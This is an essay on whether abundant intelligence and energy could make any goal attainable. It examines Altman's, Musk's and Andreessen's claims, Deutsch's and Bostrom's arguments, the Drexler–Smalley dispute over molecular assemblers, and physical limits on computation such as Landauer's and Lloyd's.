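# Physical, Economic and Informational Limits on What a Transformative Technology Could Achieve

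## What would it mean for a technology to make any goal attainable?

Some of the people who build and finance artificial intelligence expect that it will mean anyone can have almost anything. They reason that achieving a goal takes intelligence to work out how and energy to do it, so once both are plentiful, nothing else should stand in the way. How far this could hold, for AI or for any other technology, depends partly on physics and economics. It also depends on what "can have" means, and the people who make the claim use the phrase in several senses.

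A transformative technology is one that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Advanced AI is the main candidate. AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025, forecast that AI would pass that mark within a decade, according to the summary in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

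A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. To study limits, Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, consider a stronger version that has arbitrarily much thinking power, memory and computing hardware but is still bound by the laws of physics. Any limit on this version also applies to weaker ones.

### What Altman, Musk and Andreessen claim

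In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay published on 10 June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman describes intelligence and energy as the long-standing limits on human progress. He expects both to become abundant in the 2030s and concludes that "with abundant intelligence and energy (and good governance), we can theoretically have anything else." In his scenario, people build the first million humanoid robots by conventional means. Those robots then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots, chip plants and data centres, and the price of intelligence falls towards the price of electricity.

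Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, makes the claim more often and with fewer conditions. In November 2025 he guessed that money would stop being relevant if AI and robotics kept improving (Fortune, 2025). A month later, according to Royle's *Bad luck, six-figure earners* (2025), he spoke of "a future where anyone can have anything" and named Iain M. Banks's Culture novels as the best imagining of it. In July 2026, in the interview behind The Economist's *Elon Musk’s vision of the future*, he said this future would arrive within ten years. By late October he was calling it pointless to save for the distant future, which prompted Mint's *Should you stop saving for retirement?* (2026). At an investment conference in November he said that anyone could wish for a castle and a superintelligence would make it "as a side project", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots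 Will Eliminate Scarcity*. The Economist notes that this optimism conveniently serves his interests, since his companies make the robots and the AI, which is a reason for caution but not evidence against the forecast.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) says that there is no material problem that more technology cannot solve, and calls AI a "universal problem solver". He expects all physical goods to become "as cheap as pencils" if people make intelligence and energy too cheap to meter. This follows only for goods whose cost ultimately comes from intelligence and energy. Land is an obvious exception, and so is anything that takes a fixed amount of time to make.

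The three disagree more than they seem to about whether human wants can be fully met. Musk told his November audience that superintelligence would "saturate" all human needs. Andreessen, following the economist Milton Friedman, holds that human wants and needs are infinite, and he infers that demand and job growth can go on forever. If he is right, no amount of production can give everyone everything they want, and some way of deciding who gets what will still be needed, whether or not it looks like money. Altman is closer to Andreessen, since he expects people to find new things to want and expectations to rise along with capabilities. Andreessen also says that he is not a Utopian and that the use of natural resources has sharp limits.

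### Four questions in one

"Anyone can have anything" runs together four questions:

1. Is the thing possible in principle, meaning that no law of physics, logic or mathematics rules it out?
2. Is there a path to it from here, starting with the knowledge, tools and materials that people now have?
3. How long does it take, and how much does it cost?
4. Can everyone who wants it have it?

A goal is attainable on demand only if whoever wants it can get it soon after asking, at a cost they can bear. Musk's claim about the castle is of this kind. Altman's "theoretically" commits him to much less, perhaps only to possibility in principle, and he concedes, in his parenthetical remark about good governance, that who gets what is a separate matter. Much writing about the far future concerns what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls technological maturity, a state in which control over nature is close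 to the maximum possible. Such a state could be achievable but still very far off. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, makes a similar distinction by asking how much more capable than humans AI could become and, separately, how easily it could get there.

Five goals show how the answers come apart.

A cure for a particular cancer is the most favourable case for such a technology. Doctors already cure most cases of testicular cancer, so no law of nature makes all tumours incurable. For a cancer that resists every present treatment, researchers have to find a cure by trying things on cells, animals and patients, which takes years. Once they find one, curing one patient takes nothing from another, and a drug that is hard to discover is often cheap to copy.

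Whether physics rules out a goal can depend on how the goal is worded. Reaching another star within a year is impossible if the year is measured on Earth, because the nearest star after the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.2 light years away and nothing travels faster than light. Physics does allow the trip if the year is measured by the traveller. Moving clocks run slow, so at about 97 per cent of the speed of light the traveller would age one year while a little over four years passed on Earth. The engineering problem would still be enormous. Bringing one tonne to that speed takes roughly 3 × 10²⁰ joules, about half of the world's annual energy use, before counting braking or engine losses. Speeding up also takes time, and a crew that can bear no more than ordinary Earth gravity would need about three and a half years on board.

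A bigger computer would not make it possible to predict whether it will rain on a given town on a given afternoon thirty days from now. The atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that small uncertainties grow exponentially until detailed prediction fails. Heninger and Johnson report that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess from the local historical climate. Better instruments help, but each further improvement in accuracy extends the forecast only a little. Heninger and Johnson also argue that part of the uncertainty comes from quantum effects, which no instrument can remove.

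Many people own a private beach, so the goal is possible and the way to reach it is known, though expensive. Giving one to everyone is much harder. The world has about 356,000 kilometres of coastline, including rocks and ice, and a little over eight billion people, which comes to about four centimetres each. Giving every person fifty metres would take more than a thousand times as much coast as there is. With enough energy, builders could make a great many artificial beaches, so the goal may be attainable if any sand and water will do, but not if everyone wants a stretch of the actual Mediterranean. Royle raises the same difficulty with Musk when she asks who, in a world without money, gets the larger home in the better location. A superintelligence may be able to build castles, but the supply of hilltops with a view of the sea is limited.

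One person can be the best chess player in the world, but not everyone can be at the same time. Machines have played better than any person for decades, and technology could make every person a stronger player than today's champion, though there would still be only one first place. Chess rank is a positional good, something people value for rank or exclusivity.

### Hard limits, bottlenecks and conflicts

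These goals run into obstacles of different kinds, and the difference decides whether more intelligence or energy would help.

A hard limit, such as the speed of light, comes from physics, logic or mathematics, and no effort can remove it. But a physical limit is only as certain as the physics behind it. *What could a superintelligent AI do*, a question-and-answer page on AI, argues that a superintelligence might find that present physics is wrong, just as observers found conditions in which Newton's well-supported theory of gravity failed, and so might do things that now look impossible. However, Einstein's correction to Newton's mechanics also added a limit, a top speed. Better physics may lift some limits and reveal others, so nobody can plan on limits being lifted.

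A bottleneck is a scarce input that limits the whole result now but that people could expand or replace with time. Altman's first million robots are a bottleneck, but he argues that robots can relieve the shortage themselves by building more robots. Clinical trials are a bottleneck for the cancer cure, and they are harder to speed up because part of the delay is waiting to see whether patients stay well.

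Whether a bottleneck can be overcome depends a good deal on its size, which is usually measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The shortage of coast in the beach example is about three orders of magnitude, and Andreessen's proposal to raise energy use a thousandfold is also three. People have often closed gaps of that kind. Computers, for example, became a million times cheaper to run, or six orders of magnitude, in a few decades. A gap of thirty orders of magnitude is for most purposes impossible to close, even where no law forbids it, so some bottlenecks behave like hard limits on any timescale a person would care about.

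Two goals conflict when each is attainable alone but the two cannot be attained together. If two people both want to be world champion, the conflict is logical, but if they want the same bay, it is geographic and a second bay might settle it. One person's wants can also conflict. Altman points out that social media feeds are very good at giving users what they want in the next minute, at the expense of what they want over the long term. A machine that grants wishes would have to choose which of those wants to grant.

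Abundance can also create new conflicts. Kirgis (2026), in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, builds on Herbert Simon's observation that a wealth of information produces a poverty of attention. For each thing AI makes plentiful, he asks what it makes scarce. A machine can write a novel for everyone who wants to be a novelist, but it cannot give each of them a million human readers. Some of his pairs are looser than Simon's, such as his view that abundant agency makes collaboration scarce, and he supports them with reasoning, not measurements. He calls the visions of abundance incomplete rather than false, which seems about right.

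### Gods, and things well short of gods

*The tyranny of the god scenario* (Wulfsohn, 2018) gives a candid first-hand account of why talk of unlimited power comes so readily, even though the obstacles are easy to list. Michael Wulfsohn, who worked with the research group AI Impacts, had come to picture the future of AI as the sudden arrival of a machine with complete power over humanity, which would bring either salvation or extinction. Although he would have put the probability of this well under 50 per cent, it still dominated his thinking. He "paid lip service" to alternatives, such as AI slowly surpassing human ability or humans keeping control, but his mind kept drifting back to the god scenario.

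He gives several reasons. The scenario had the appeal of science fiction, he had read about it in gripping prose, and famous people worried about it. He also prized his own intelligence so highly that a being with limitless intelligence both terrified and thrilled him. The scenario's hold on him weakened mostly because he worked on other cases, and partly because he talked to colleagues. Studying AI safety as a global public good made him think concretely about worlds with several powerful AI systems. He came to think the most likely outcome was that humans would keep control while several world powers got advanced AI at about the same time, leaving present institutions in place with all their problems.

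This is one man's introspection, and he says he has no basis for concluding that the habit has led AI safety researchers into bad decisions. He still regards the god scenario as a real possibility. But the habit is easy to find in others. Heninger and Johnson suspect that the possibility of superintelligence takes up too much of people's thinking in general. On 1 December 2026 Musk told an interviewer that people might create a superintelligence resembling a god and that someone would inevitably worship it, according to Gândul's Romanian report *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026).

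A superintelligence could be far more capable than people without being all-powerful. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, discuss this in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* on the book's website. They accept that physics sets limits but argue that these lie far above the human brain, using speed as an illustration. A transistor switches billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, a gap of seven orders of magnitude. Even if doing the work of one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in sequence, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person.

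Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as a bound on only one aspect of what is physically possible. It covers the passing of a signal but not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, on which they say scientists have no consensus. Even so, the estimate could be far off without changing the conclusion. It is less clear how much the speed would help. To a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours, waiting one day for a cell culture to grow would feel like 27 years, and the mind would run out of useful things to think about the experiment long before the result came in.

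They add that superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, and cite the Spanish conquistadors, who had the same brains as the people they conquered and somewhat better technology and planning. This example is weaker than it looks, because smallpox and large armies of local allies contributed much to the conquest, but the general point does not depend on it. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, a forum post, gives the more everyday example of Trevor Rainbolt, who correctly guessed that a photograph of only blue sky came from Indonesia. His guess broke no law of physics, though most people would have thought it impossible.

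By contrast, another post, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, predicts that a superintelligence managing a paperclip factory would rediscover most of what managers already know about good equipment, cheap metal and economies of scale, and apply it faster and better. Both posts are probably right about their own examples. Paperclip production is well understood, so there is little left to discover, but hardly anyone had tried to learn to identify a location from a patch of sky. The room for improvement therefore has to be judged task by task.

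A limit on one ability does not always limit the goals that seem to depend on it. A commenter on the forum copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* objected that Heninger and Johnson had conflated the claim that a superintelligence would not know everything with the claim that it would have little headroom above humans. The commenter wrote that someone with such a machine would ask it for plans that work without predicting unpredictable things, rather than for the predictions themselves. For example, a couple who cannot know whether it will rain on their wedding in thirty days can still hire a tent.

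## Is everything that physics allows within reach, given enough knowledge?

A goal can be possible in principle and still have no path to it from here. The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks this is less common than people suppose. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that anyone with the right knowledge can achieve anything the laws of nature don't forbid. If he is right, ignorance is the only obstacle to any possible goal, and a superintelligence's greatest strength would be removing ignorance.

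### The argument, step by step

Deutsch begins by sorting all conceivable changes to physical objects, in a passage that the newsletter post *Travelling at the speed of light* reproduces. Faster-than-light communication never happens, because the laws of nature forbid it. Stars form out of hydrogen without help. Raw materials turn into a radio telescope, or air and water into a tree, only where the necessary knowledge is present, in brains or in genes. He denies that there are also changes which the laws permit but which no technology could ever bring about. The denial rests on a proof by contradiction:

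1. Suppose that no law forbids some change, and yet technology could never achieve it, whatever anyone knew.
2. That permanent failure would be a regularity in nature, which people could test.
3. Every regularity in nature has an explanation.
4. The explanation would be a law of nature, or a consequence of one.
5. So a law forbids the change after all, which contradicts step 1.

Not every physicist accepts step 3. Michael Berry (2011), reviewing *The Beginning of Infinity* for Times Higher Education, holds that physicists postulate the principles of a fundamental theory and cannot explain them. This barely weakens the argument, because a regularity with no exceptions and no explanation is a fundamental law, so the barrier would still come from a law.

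Step 2 needs more care, because some things never happen even though no law forbids them. The philosophers' stock example is a solid gold sphere a mile across. It would weigh about 42 billion tonnes, roughly 200,000 times all the gold ever mined, so probably nobody will ever make one. Deutsch deals with such cases in *Constructor Theory* (2012), a paper that proposes to rebuild physics on the distinction between possible and impossible tasks. He counts a task as possible if the laws of physics set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a device could perform it or on how well the device could keep its ability to do so again. Accidental failures do not make a task impossible, and neither do "parochial" obstacles, meaning a shortage of knowledge or wealth. Only an obstacle that no amount of knowledge could overcome would amount to a law.

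That repairs step 2, but it also makes the argument close to true by definition. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* raises the complaint that "problems are soluble if we know how" is a tautology, and replies that the claim has substance because Deutsch denies that there are any barriers to knowledge. The argument therefore depends on a premise missing from the numbered steps, that every barrier is either a law of physics or a lack of knowledge.

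### Time, money and other people

Judging by ordinary failures, time, materials and the consent of others also seem to belong on that short list. Deutsch excludes materials by definition. He defines an entity's wealth as the set of transformations it could perform without creating new knowledge, and says that wealth has always consisted fundamentally of knowledge.

History gives some support to Deutsch's view. Berry retells a story from the book about colour television in the 1970s, which depended on the rare element europium for its red phosphor. A friend of Deutsch's argued that society would split into people who could afford a set and people who could not. The friend had not imagined that engineers would find other ways to make a colour display, although the fluorescent tubes behind early flat screens still used europium. The apparent shortage was largely due to the limits of what engineers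 knew, rather than to the amount of europium in the Earth's crust.

A harder case is Albert Alexander, an Oxford policeman who in February 1941 became one of the first patients to receive penicillin. He began to recover within a day. His doctors ran out of the drug after five days, although they had been extracting it from his urine to use again, and he died in March. They knew what would cure him but could not make enough of it. Within three years, better strains of mould and deep fermentation tanks had solved the supply problem, so in one sense they did lack knowledge. But even with a perfect plan for a fermentation plant, they could not have built one within days.

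Deutsch's wording covers this, because his dichotomy applies to each change attempted "in a given time with given resources" and under any other stated conditions. Curing Alexander in a week with the materials at hand is a different transformation from curing him eventually, somewhere. If no sequence of permitted events led from that laboratory to a cure in time, the laws of nature forbade it. They may not have, since someone with perfect knowledge might have found another remedy in a local plant. The dichotomy survives every example of this sort because the description of the task includes each deadline or budget. As a result, many things people want count as forbidden by the laws of nature.

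Deutsch gives the example of turning a given mass of hydrogen into a larger mass of gold with a fixed allowance of energy. Since energy and mass are equivalent, the allowance must at least make up the difference in mass. Turning a gram of hydrogen into a kilogram of gold takes about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, more than an hour of the whole world's energy use, and is impossible with less. On a chart of such tasks, the line between possible and impossible therefore also shows how much energy the gold requires. Read this way, the dichotomy is compatible with almost any degree of scarcity, and it gives no reason to think that a goal is attainable on demand.

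Some tasks might need a machine that could keep working if it already existed but that nobody could build from anything found in nature. Deutsch calls such tasks impossible too. He calls the version of a task that includes gathering all the means to do it "pharaonic", after the pharaoh who made his slaves find their own materials for bricks. The available resources vary with place and time, so a pharaonic task can be possible from one starting point but not from another.

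The largest gap in the condition "given the right knowledge" is that the knowledge itself may be out of reach. A 256-bit encryption key is one of about 10⁷⁷ possible strings. Anyone who has the key can open the file at once. Unless the cipher has a flaw, the only way to find the key is to guess, and a machine that tried a trillion trillion keys every second would need more than 10⁴⁵ years to go through them all. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Horgan asked about war, and Deutsch replied that only the laws of physics put insuperable impediments in the way of creating knowledge. He could consistently say the same about the key, because finding it is itself a transformation, and the laws forbid it with any realistic resources.

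*Constructor theory of time* (Deutsch and Marletto, 2025) describes a stricter example from quantum theory. An electron's spin behaves somewhat like an arrow. For any line in space chosen in advance, the laws of physics allow a device that reverses arrows lying along it. But they forbid a single device that can do this for every line without information about which line the arrow lies along. So even if there is a device for every task, there need not be one device that performs every task without being given the task. Deutsch conjectures that physics allows a universal constructor, a machine that can be programmed to perform any possible task, but its user would have to specify the task.

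### What the reviewers objected to

The philosopher of physics David Albert reviewed Deutsch's book in The New York Times, and Why Evolution Is True's *An intriguing new book* (2011) quotes him at length. Albert found the book "brilliant and exhilarating and profoundly eccentric". He says Deutsch is outright wrong to insist that Hugh Everett's idea of endlessly branching universes is the only explanation of how particles behave, but the "momentous dichotomy" does not depend on Everett's idea. Albert's other complaint, that Deutsch writes as if he were presenting a system of almost mathematical rigour when he is not, is more relevant to the dichotomy. Its name suggests a theorem, but the claim depends heavily on what "achievable" means.

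Howard Barnum (2012), reviewing *The Beginning of Infinity* for Physics Today, points to a tension between Deutsch's confidence and his fallibilism, the view that even our best theories may be false. Barnum applies this criticism to Deutsch's claims about quantum theory. Fallibilism also makes the dichotomy harder to apply in practice, since people who may be wrong about the laws of physics may also be wrong about whether those laws forbid an untried transformation.

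The science journalist John Horgan disputes the missing premise in *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, a Scientific American post arguing that physics is already running into cognitive, physical and economic limits. For the cognitive limit he cites the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch compares this to believing in magic, which seems unfair, since Rees says only that it could be so. But the cognitive objection is weaker for technology in general, because a machine could understand what we cannot, though it might have limits of its own.

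Horgan's economic limit is harder to dismiss. In *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch* (2025) he says that physics has stalled partly because taxpayers and politicians are reluctant to pay for gigantic accelerators. Deutsch would again point to knowledge, since he counts moral knowledge as part of what determines which proposals people adopt. This stretches the word "knowledge" too far. Taxpayers who would rather have hospitals than an accelerator may already know everything relevant, so more knowledge need not change their minds.

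### Bostrom's conjecture and technological maturity

Deutsch's claim is about what people could do, while the Technological Completion Conjecture, from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is about what they will do. Bostrom conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

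The reasoning is that neglect only delays a capability. If nobody funds it, it will arrive by some indirect route, or better instruments and theories will make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Reading the first human genome took an international project thirteen years, but a laboratory can now read one in about a day. The order in which capabilities arrive may be unpredictable even if the eventual list is predictable. Bostrom makes a similar point about a traveller whose position after one hour nobody can predict, although everyone knows where she will be after five.

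Bostrom says that the conjecture could be false in two ways. First, a possible capability might be so hard to develop that even an indefinitely long effort would not achieve it. An example would be a design that, like the encryption key, people could find only by blind search. Second, a capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research in general continues. Human cloning is a candidate. In 2018, biologists announced the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep, but many countries ban the cloning of people. Such a ban would falsify the conjecture only if it held everywhere and for ever, which seems unlikely.

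Even if Deutsch's argument is sound, people might never find the right knowledge, or might not look for it.

If the conjecture is true and research goes on for long enough, the result is technological maturity, in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest level anyone could feasibly reach. The definition includes no date, and maturity would not lift hard limits or make positional goods less scarce. Bostrom also notes that obtaining a capability does not imply using it in a particular way, or at all. For example, people first landed on the Moon in 1969, but nobody has done so since 1972.

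When Horgan asked Deutsch about his utopia, Deutsch said that he opposed utopianism and that the world would never be perfected, even after people had eliminated everything that now seems a problem. The reason, according to a reader's notes on his book at sive.rs, is that our values and objectives can keep improving indefinitely. Freeman Dyson, in The New York Review of Books, highlighted the two sentences that Deutsch imagines carved in stone, "problems are inevitable" and "problems are soluble". Musk's promise that anyone could have anything reflects only the second.

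Whether Deutsch disagrees with Bostrom here depends on what maturity includes. A civilisation could acquire a fixed set of basic capabilities, such as halting ageing or travelling at close to the speed of light, and still keep finding new problems. But if useful knowledge has no limit, "close to the highest level" has a clear meaning only for quantities that physics limits, such as speed.

### Studying machines that nobody can build

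To judge whether a technology is possible before anyone can build it, Bostrom recommends what the engineer Eric Drexler calls theoretical applied science, also known as exploratory engineering. It uses established laws and computer simulation to work out the properties of physical systems, including ones that cannot yet be manufactured. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did this kind of analysis for spaceflight in 1903, 54 years before Sputnik, when he published calculations showing that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit. His equations were right, but they didn't show when such a rocket would be built or what it would cost.

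Exploratory engineers cannot test a prototype, so they use wide safety margins. They ask whether some device of a given kind would work, and leave the best design to people who will be able to build it. The answer is a lower bound on what technology could do, but it can be wrong if the calculation omits an important effect. Bostrom concedes that the method will not always give an uncontroversial yes or no. Deutsch argues that physics as usually practised can show that a task is impossible, but cannot show that it is possible until someone has designed a device that would do it. He lists the dispute over molecular assemblers among those that participants have argued more from intuition than from science.

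### Drexler, Smalley and the fingers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, devices that would build things by guiding reactive molecules into place with atomic precision, and in *Nanosystems* (1992) he worked out the engineering. If assemblers are feasible, they could make a very wide range of physical goods from the right data file and some common elements.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, argued in Scientific American in 2001 that molecular assemblers are physically impossible, giving two reasons. To control a reaction, an assembler would need to hold every atom near the reaction site, but its fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom bonded to a finger would not come off when it should.

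Drexler replied in an open letter, published with the rest of the exchange in the Chemical & Engineering News feature *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). He wrote that his assemblers neither had nor needed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines inside cells, work by positioning whole molecules, which then react. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, which the Foresight Institute, an organisation Drexler co-founded, reported as a change in his position. But Smalley argued that enzymes work only in water, and that nothing that works in water can make silicon crystals, steel or most of the other materials modern technology uses.

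Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together in what he called machine-phase chemistry. Holding molecules in the right alignment would speed up the wanted reaction and keep them away from partners that would cause unwanted ones. He calculated that, for suitably chosen reactants, each device could perform about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer's switches. Smalley still disagreed, and compared pushing two molecules together to pushing a boy and a girl together and expecting them to fall in love. He said that a reaction would usually follow, but the wrong one, and that very few reactions would work reliably this way.

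Smalley's argument about water was the weaker of his two. Chemists make silicon crystals and many other things without water, and by the 1980s biochemists had shown that some enzymes keep working in almost dry organic solvents. In June 2004 Drexler said that no scientist he knew of had been willing to endorse the water argument, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. The argument about the short list is much better, because no general principle settles it and researchers have to find out, reaction by reaction, what positional control can do.

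In a 2014 interview with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the scientist Adam Marblestone judged that molecular manufacturing appeared compatible in principle with known physics. But Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus on whether it was feasible, or on how and when it might be developed. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) still placed the field at an early stage and complained that older, speculative papers dominated its literature.

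Evidence on the short list began to arrive in 2026. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can work on a surface atom by atom, to build carbon structures on hydrogen-covered silicon. They controlled both where the atoms went and how they bonded. The method positions molecules mechanically to direct the bonding, without relying on heat, light or electronic excitation, which is very nearly what Drexler described. A month later, in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), a team at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa reported adding carbon atoms to a clean silicon crystal and removing silicon atoms from it. The work used no liquid water or enzymes, so Smalley was wrong to think that precise chemistry of this kind needs them. However,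 the list of proven reactions is still short, and the team is working on a flat surface with a few atoms at a time.

Drexler closed his open letter with Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, while those who call something impossible are probably wrong. After twenty-three years, the first half looks like a fair criticism of Drexler and the second a fair criticism of Smalley.

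The remaining gap is mostly in speed and scale. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports on an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that moves individual molecules. According to Techno-Science's *Esta IA constrói um material, molécula por molécula*, it arranged 37 carbon monoxide molecules on copper in a honeycomb pattern with an electronic signature characteristic of graphene. The job took about 900 moves and more than 25 hours, at roughly a minute a move, and a human operator still had to repair the microscope's tip occasionally. The system pushed molecules across a surface without bonding them into a solid, which is easier than mechanosynthesis.

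A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. Placing one atom a minute, a single tip would need about 10¹⁷ years to place them all, several million times the age of the universe. At Drexler's million steps a second, it would still need 1.6 billion years, and finishing in an hour would take about fourteen trillion devices working at once. Drexler's plan is for the factories to build more factories, and about 44 doublings would turn one device into fourteen trillion, but no laboratory has yet built a device that could make the first copy.

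## How much computation do the laws of physics allow?

Some of the knowledge needed to reach a goal can come from calculation instead of experiment. Tsiolkovsky worked out with pencil and paper what a rocket could do, and chemists with enough computing power could predict which of Drexler's reactions will work before trying them. A superintelligence would itself be a computation running on a physical machine. Physics limits that machine's heat, speed, memory and size, and physicists have quantified each limit.

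### The energy cost of erasing a bit

A bit is the smallest unit of information, a 0 or a 1. Computers erase bits whenever they overwrite a memory cell or throw away an intermediate result. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found that erasing a bit requires a minimum amount of energy.

*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Seth Lloyd, 2000) gives a short version of the argument. Before a bit is erased, it can be in either of two physical states, and afterwards it is always in the same one. But the basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so the difference between the old 0 and the old 1 must still exist somewhere. If that difference is now stored in another bit the computer can read, the computer has only moved the information. To erase it, the computer must push it into something nobody keeps track of, such as the random motion of nearby molecules.

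Erasing a bit doubles the number of states that the surroundings might be in. Physicists define entropy as *k* ln *W*, where *W* is the number of possible states and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Doubling *W* therefore adds *k* ln 2. Adding that much entropy to surroundings at temperature *T* takes at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, which is Landauer's limit. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule is therefore enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

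The argument applies only to irreversible steps, in which different inputs lead to the same output. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who has the output can work out the input, and no information is lost. An AND gate gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three pairs of inputs. Lloyd recounts that in the 1950s John von Neumann supposed that every logical operation must dissipate *kT* ln 2 of energy, and that this turned out to be false.

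The minimum energy for erasing a bit falls with temperature, but cooling a computer doesn't lower the total minimum if the heat still ends up in a warm room. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that works at −269 °C. Each flip uses an estimated five times the limit for that temperature, which is still well below the minimum for an erasure at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator would need about 70 joules of work to move each joule of heat into a warm room, and adding that work brings the minimum back to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Real refrigerators need much more, and Amir notes that the cooling considerably shrinks the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. Only a colder place to dump the heat, such as deep space, would lower the total minimum.

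### Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop

Lloyd asked how powerful a computer could be if it weighed one kilogram, filled one litre and was limited only by the laws of physics. He called it the "ultimate laptop".

A computer's maximum speed depends on its energy. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy *E* needs a time of at least π*ħ*/(2*E*) to change into a fully distinguishable state, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. A logical operation requires such a change, so a computer can perform at most 2*E*/(π*ħ*) operations a second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule it contains. It need not use up this energy, because a gate can return its share after each step. Splitting the work among many processors does not raise the total rate, because each one then has less energy and runs proportionally slower.

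Lloyd assumed that his laptop could use the energy of its whole mass, *mc*², which is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a count of the world's AI chips by the research group Epoch AI. The total was equivalent to 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision arithmetic operations a second, or 3 × 10²² for all of them. Even if each arithmetic operation takes a thousand logical ones, the laptop would be about 10²⁵ times faster than all the chips together.

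A system with *W* distinguishable states can store log₂ *W* bits, so its entropy determines its memory. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived an upper limit of 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2) bits for any object of energy *E* that fits in a sphere of radius *R*, where *c* is the speed of light. For one kilogram in one litre, this limit is about 10⁴² bits. Lloyd estimates far less for the laptop, about 2 × 10³¹ bits, because he models its contents as radiation, and only a black hole reaches Bekenstein's limit. The limit shrinks with the radius, so a one-kilogram black hole would store only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, about five petabytes, and Lloyd estimates that it would evaporate in 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

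The last limit is the speed of light. A signal needs a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimetres, and in that time each bit of the ultimate laptop could flip about ten billion times. Distant parts of the machine therefore have to work almost independently, which suits a problem that splits into many separate pieces but not a long chain of steps that each need the previous result. The delay grows with the size of the computer, to about 40 milliseconds across one the size of the Earth and about 17 minutes across a shell of machines built around the Sun at the Earth's distance.

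Nobody could build the ultimate laptop with known technology, and Lloyd did not propose building one. Its memory would look like "a thermonuclear explosion". The machine would also make errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, which releases heat. Lloyd calculates that even at one error in ten billion operations, it would have to get rid of 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat, slightly more than the Sun's total output.

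He also considers a less extreme design that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus of an ordinary solid and lets the atoms interact as they normally do. It could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, but reading out 10²³ bits through a single channel at a trillion bits a second would take about three thousand years.

### Forethought's estimate of the distance left

Heat will stop real computers from improving long before they reach Lloyd's figures. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (March 2025) estimates how much "effective compute" AI could gain before reaching physical limits, setting aside regulation and other human obstacles. Effective compute is the number of calculations multiplied by how efficiently the software uses them, so an algorithm that needs half as many calculations for the same result doubles effective compute. Calculations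 are measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single additions or multiplications.

| Source of gain | Orders of magnitude | Running total | GPT-sized jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Better chips | 6 | 18 | 2 |
| More chips, powered from Earth | 5 | 23 | 2 |
| More chips, powered by the Sun's whole output | 9 | 32 | 3 |

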